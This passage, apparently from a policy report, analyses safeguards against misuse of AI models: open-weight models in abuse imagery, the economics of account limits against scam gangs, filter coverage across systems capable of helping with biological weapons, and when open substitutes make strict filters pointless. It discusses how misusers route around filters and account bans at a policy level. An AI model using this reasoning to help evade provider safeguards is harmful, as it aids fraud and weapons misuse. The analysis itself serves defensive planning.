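Better filters on closed models would barely affect people who work offline. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that open models are the preferred tool for making child sexual abuse images because they run on the user's own device, where there are few chances to moderate them. Developers can remove sexual material and pictures of children from the training data before release, and websites can refuse to host models built for abuse, but police have to deal with the copies already in circulation.

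### Bulk fraud

A single scam message causes very little harm on average, and a fraud gang needs thousands of them. Strong content filters on a few leading models are a poor use of effort against scams, since weaker models write them well enough and filters often can't tell a fake bank notice from a real one.

A gang that sends scam messages cares about the cost of each one. Suppose one message in 10,000 finds a victim, who loses $1,000, so that each message earns ten cents on average. If a new account costs $5 and lasts for 100 messages before the provider closes it, the gang pays five cents per message and makes a profit. If the provider closes accounts after 40 messages, the cost rises to 12.5 cents and the gang loses money. A safeguard could therefore end the operation even if it lets through 40 messages per account.

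A gang that can run a model itself avoids the cost of accounts altogether, so account limits wouldn't stop it. The minimum safeguards on every system should still include account limits for all hosted services, but planners shouldn't expect these to stop well-organised gangs. Email providers, phone companies and banks can act on a scam whichever model wrote it. Once the minimum safeguards are in place, extra money will probably prevent more fraud if it is spent on those defences than on further improving an AI filter.

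Large frauds need a separate calculation. A gang that clones an executive's voice to steal millions from one company sends few messages, so limits on message volume won't stop it. If a few such cases cause most of the losses, identity checks on voice-cloning services may prevent more of them than any limit on text.

### Biological weapons

Some kinds of determined misuse are rarely attempted, but one success could kill a very large number of people. Probably only a few highly capable models can give useful help with them. This is the clearest case for strong filters on a few systems, as long as those few include every system capable enough to help.

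Suppose five systems can give dangerous help, and a fifth of misusers try each one first. Four have filters that stop 99% of requests, and the fifth has none. If 90% of blocked people then try the fifth, 92% of all misusers get help. Improving the four filters from 99% to 99.9% leaves that figure at 92%. Giving the fifth system a filter that stops only 90% of requests lowers it to 12%, if 90% of blocked people, including those the fifth system blocked, try once more there. Developers that have spent years on their own filters might therefore do more good by helping the fifth system's developer build one.

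For a capable open-weight model, this work has to happen before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes using a rigorous assessment of each model's risks to decide how openly to release it, but found no commonly adopted standard for doing so. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is the most promising safeguard that remains in a downloaded copy. If a filtered model still gives substantial help with dangerous biology, restricting access to it is easier to justify than restricting access to a model whose worst use is writing scams.

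Less capable systems need only an inexpensive test to confirm that they can't give dangerous help. Strict filters on those systems would block biology students without protecting anyone. On the capable systems, vetted access can reduce the burden on professional researchers. Screening by DNA suppliers adds another obstacle, regardless of which model someone used.

### When strong filters on a few systems stop helping

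Strong safeguards on a few systems prevent harm only until people can get the same ability elsewhere. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. In the example with ten determined misusers, strong filters prevent 7,500 units of harm a month, or 45,000 over a six-month lead.

Suppose an unfiltered open-weight model gives 95% of blocked determined misusers what they want. The strong filters then prevent 4,500 units of harm a year. The weak filters prevent about 5,250, nearly all of it by stopping casual misusers who don't look for a substitute. The weak policy becomes better when *s* passes about 94%, up from 89% in the earlier table, because the open model also reduces how much harm the weak filters prevent among determined misusers.

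The change may take time. A very large model can be free to download but still need servers that a lone attacker can't afford, and smaller models may match it only on some tasks. A planner should therefore test whether a determined misuser could complete the dangerous task with the new model at a price they could afford, because a high score on a general benchmark doesn't show this.

Once a substitute passes that test, the developer should reconsider how strict its filter is. Commey shows that if an adversary already has an equivalent model, restricting another one leaves the adversary's abilities unchanged but can take a tool away from defenders. The restriction is then justified only if the misuse and other losses it prevents outweigh the lost defence. For a cyber ability, the developer might give defenders much wider access and keep only the filters that take little effort to run and stop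 casual misusers. It can then move its testers to any new ability that its next model has and no open model does.
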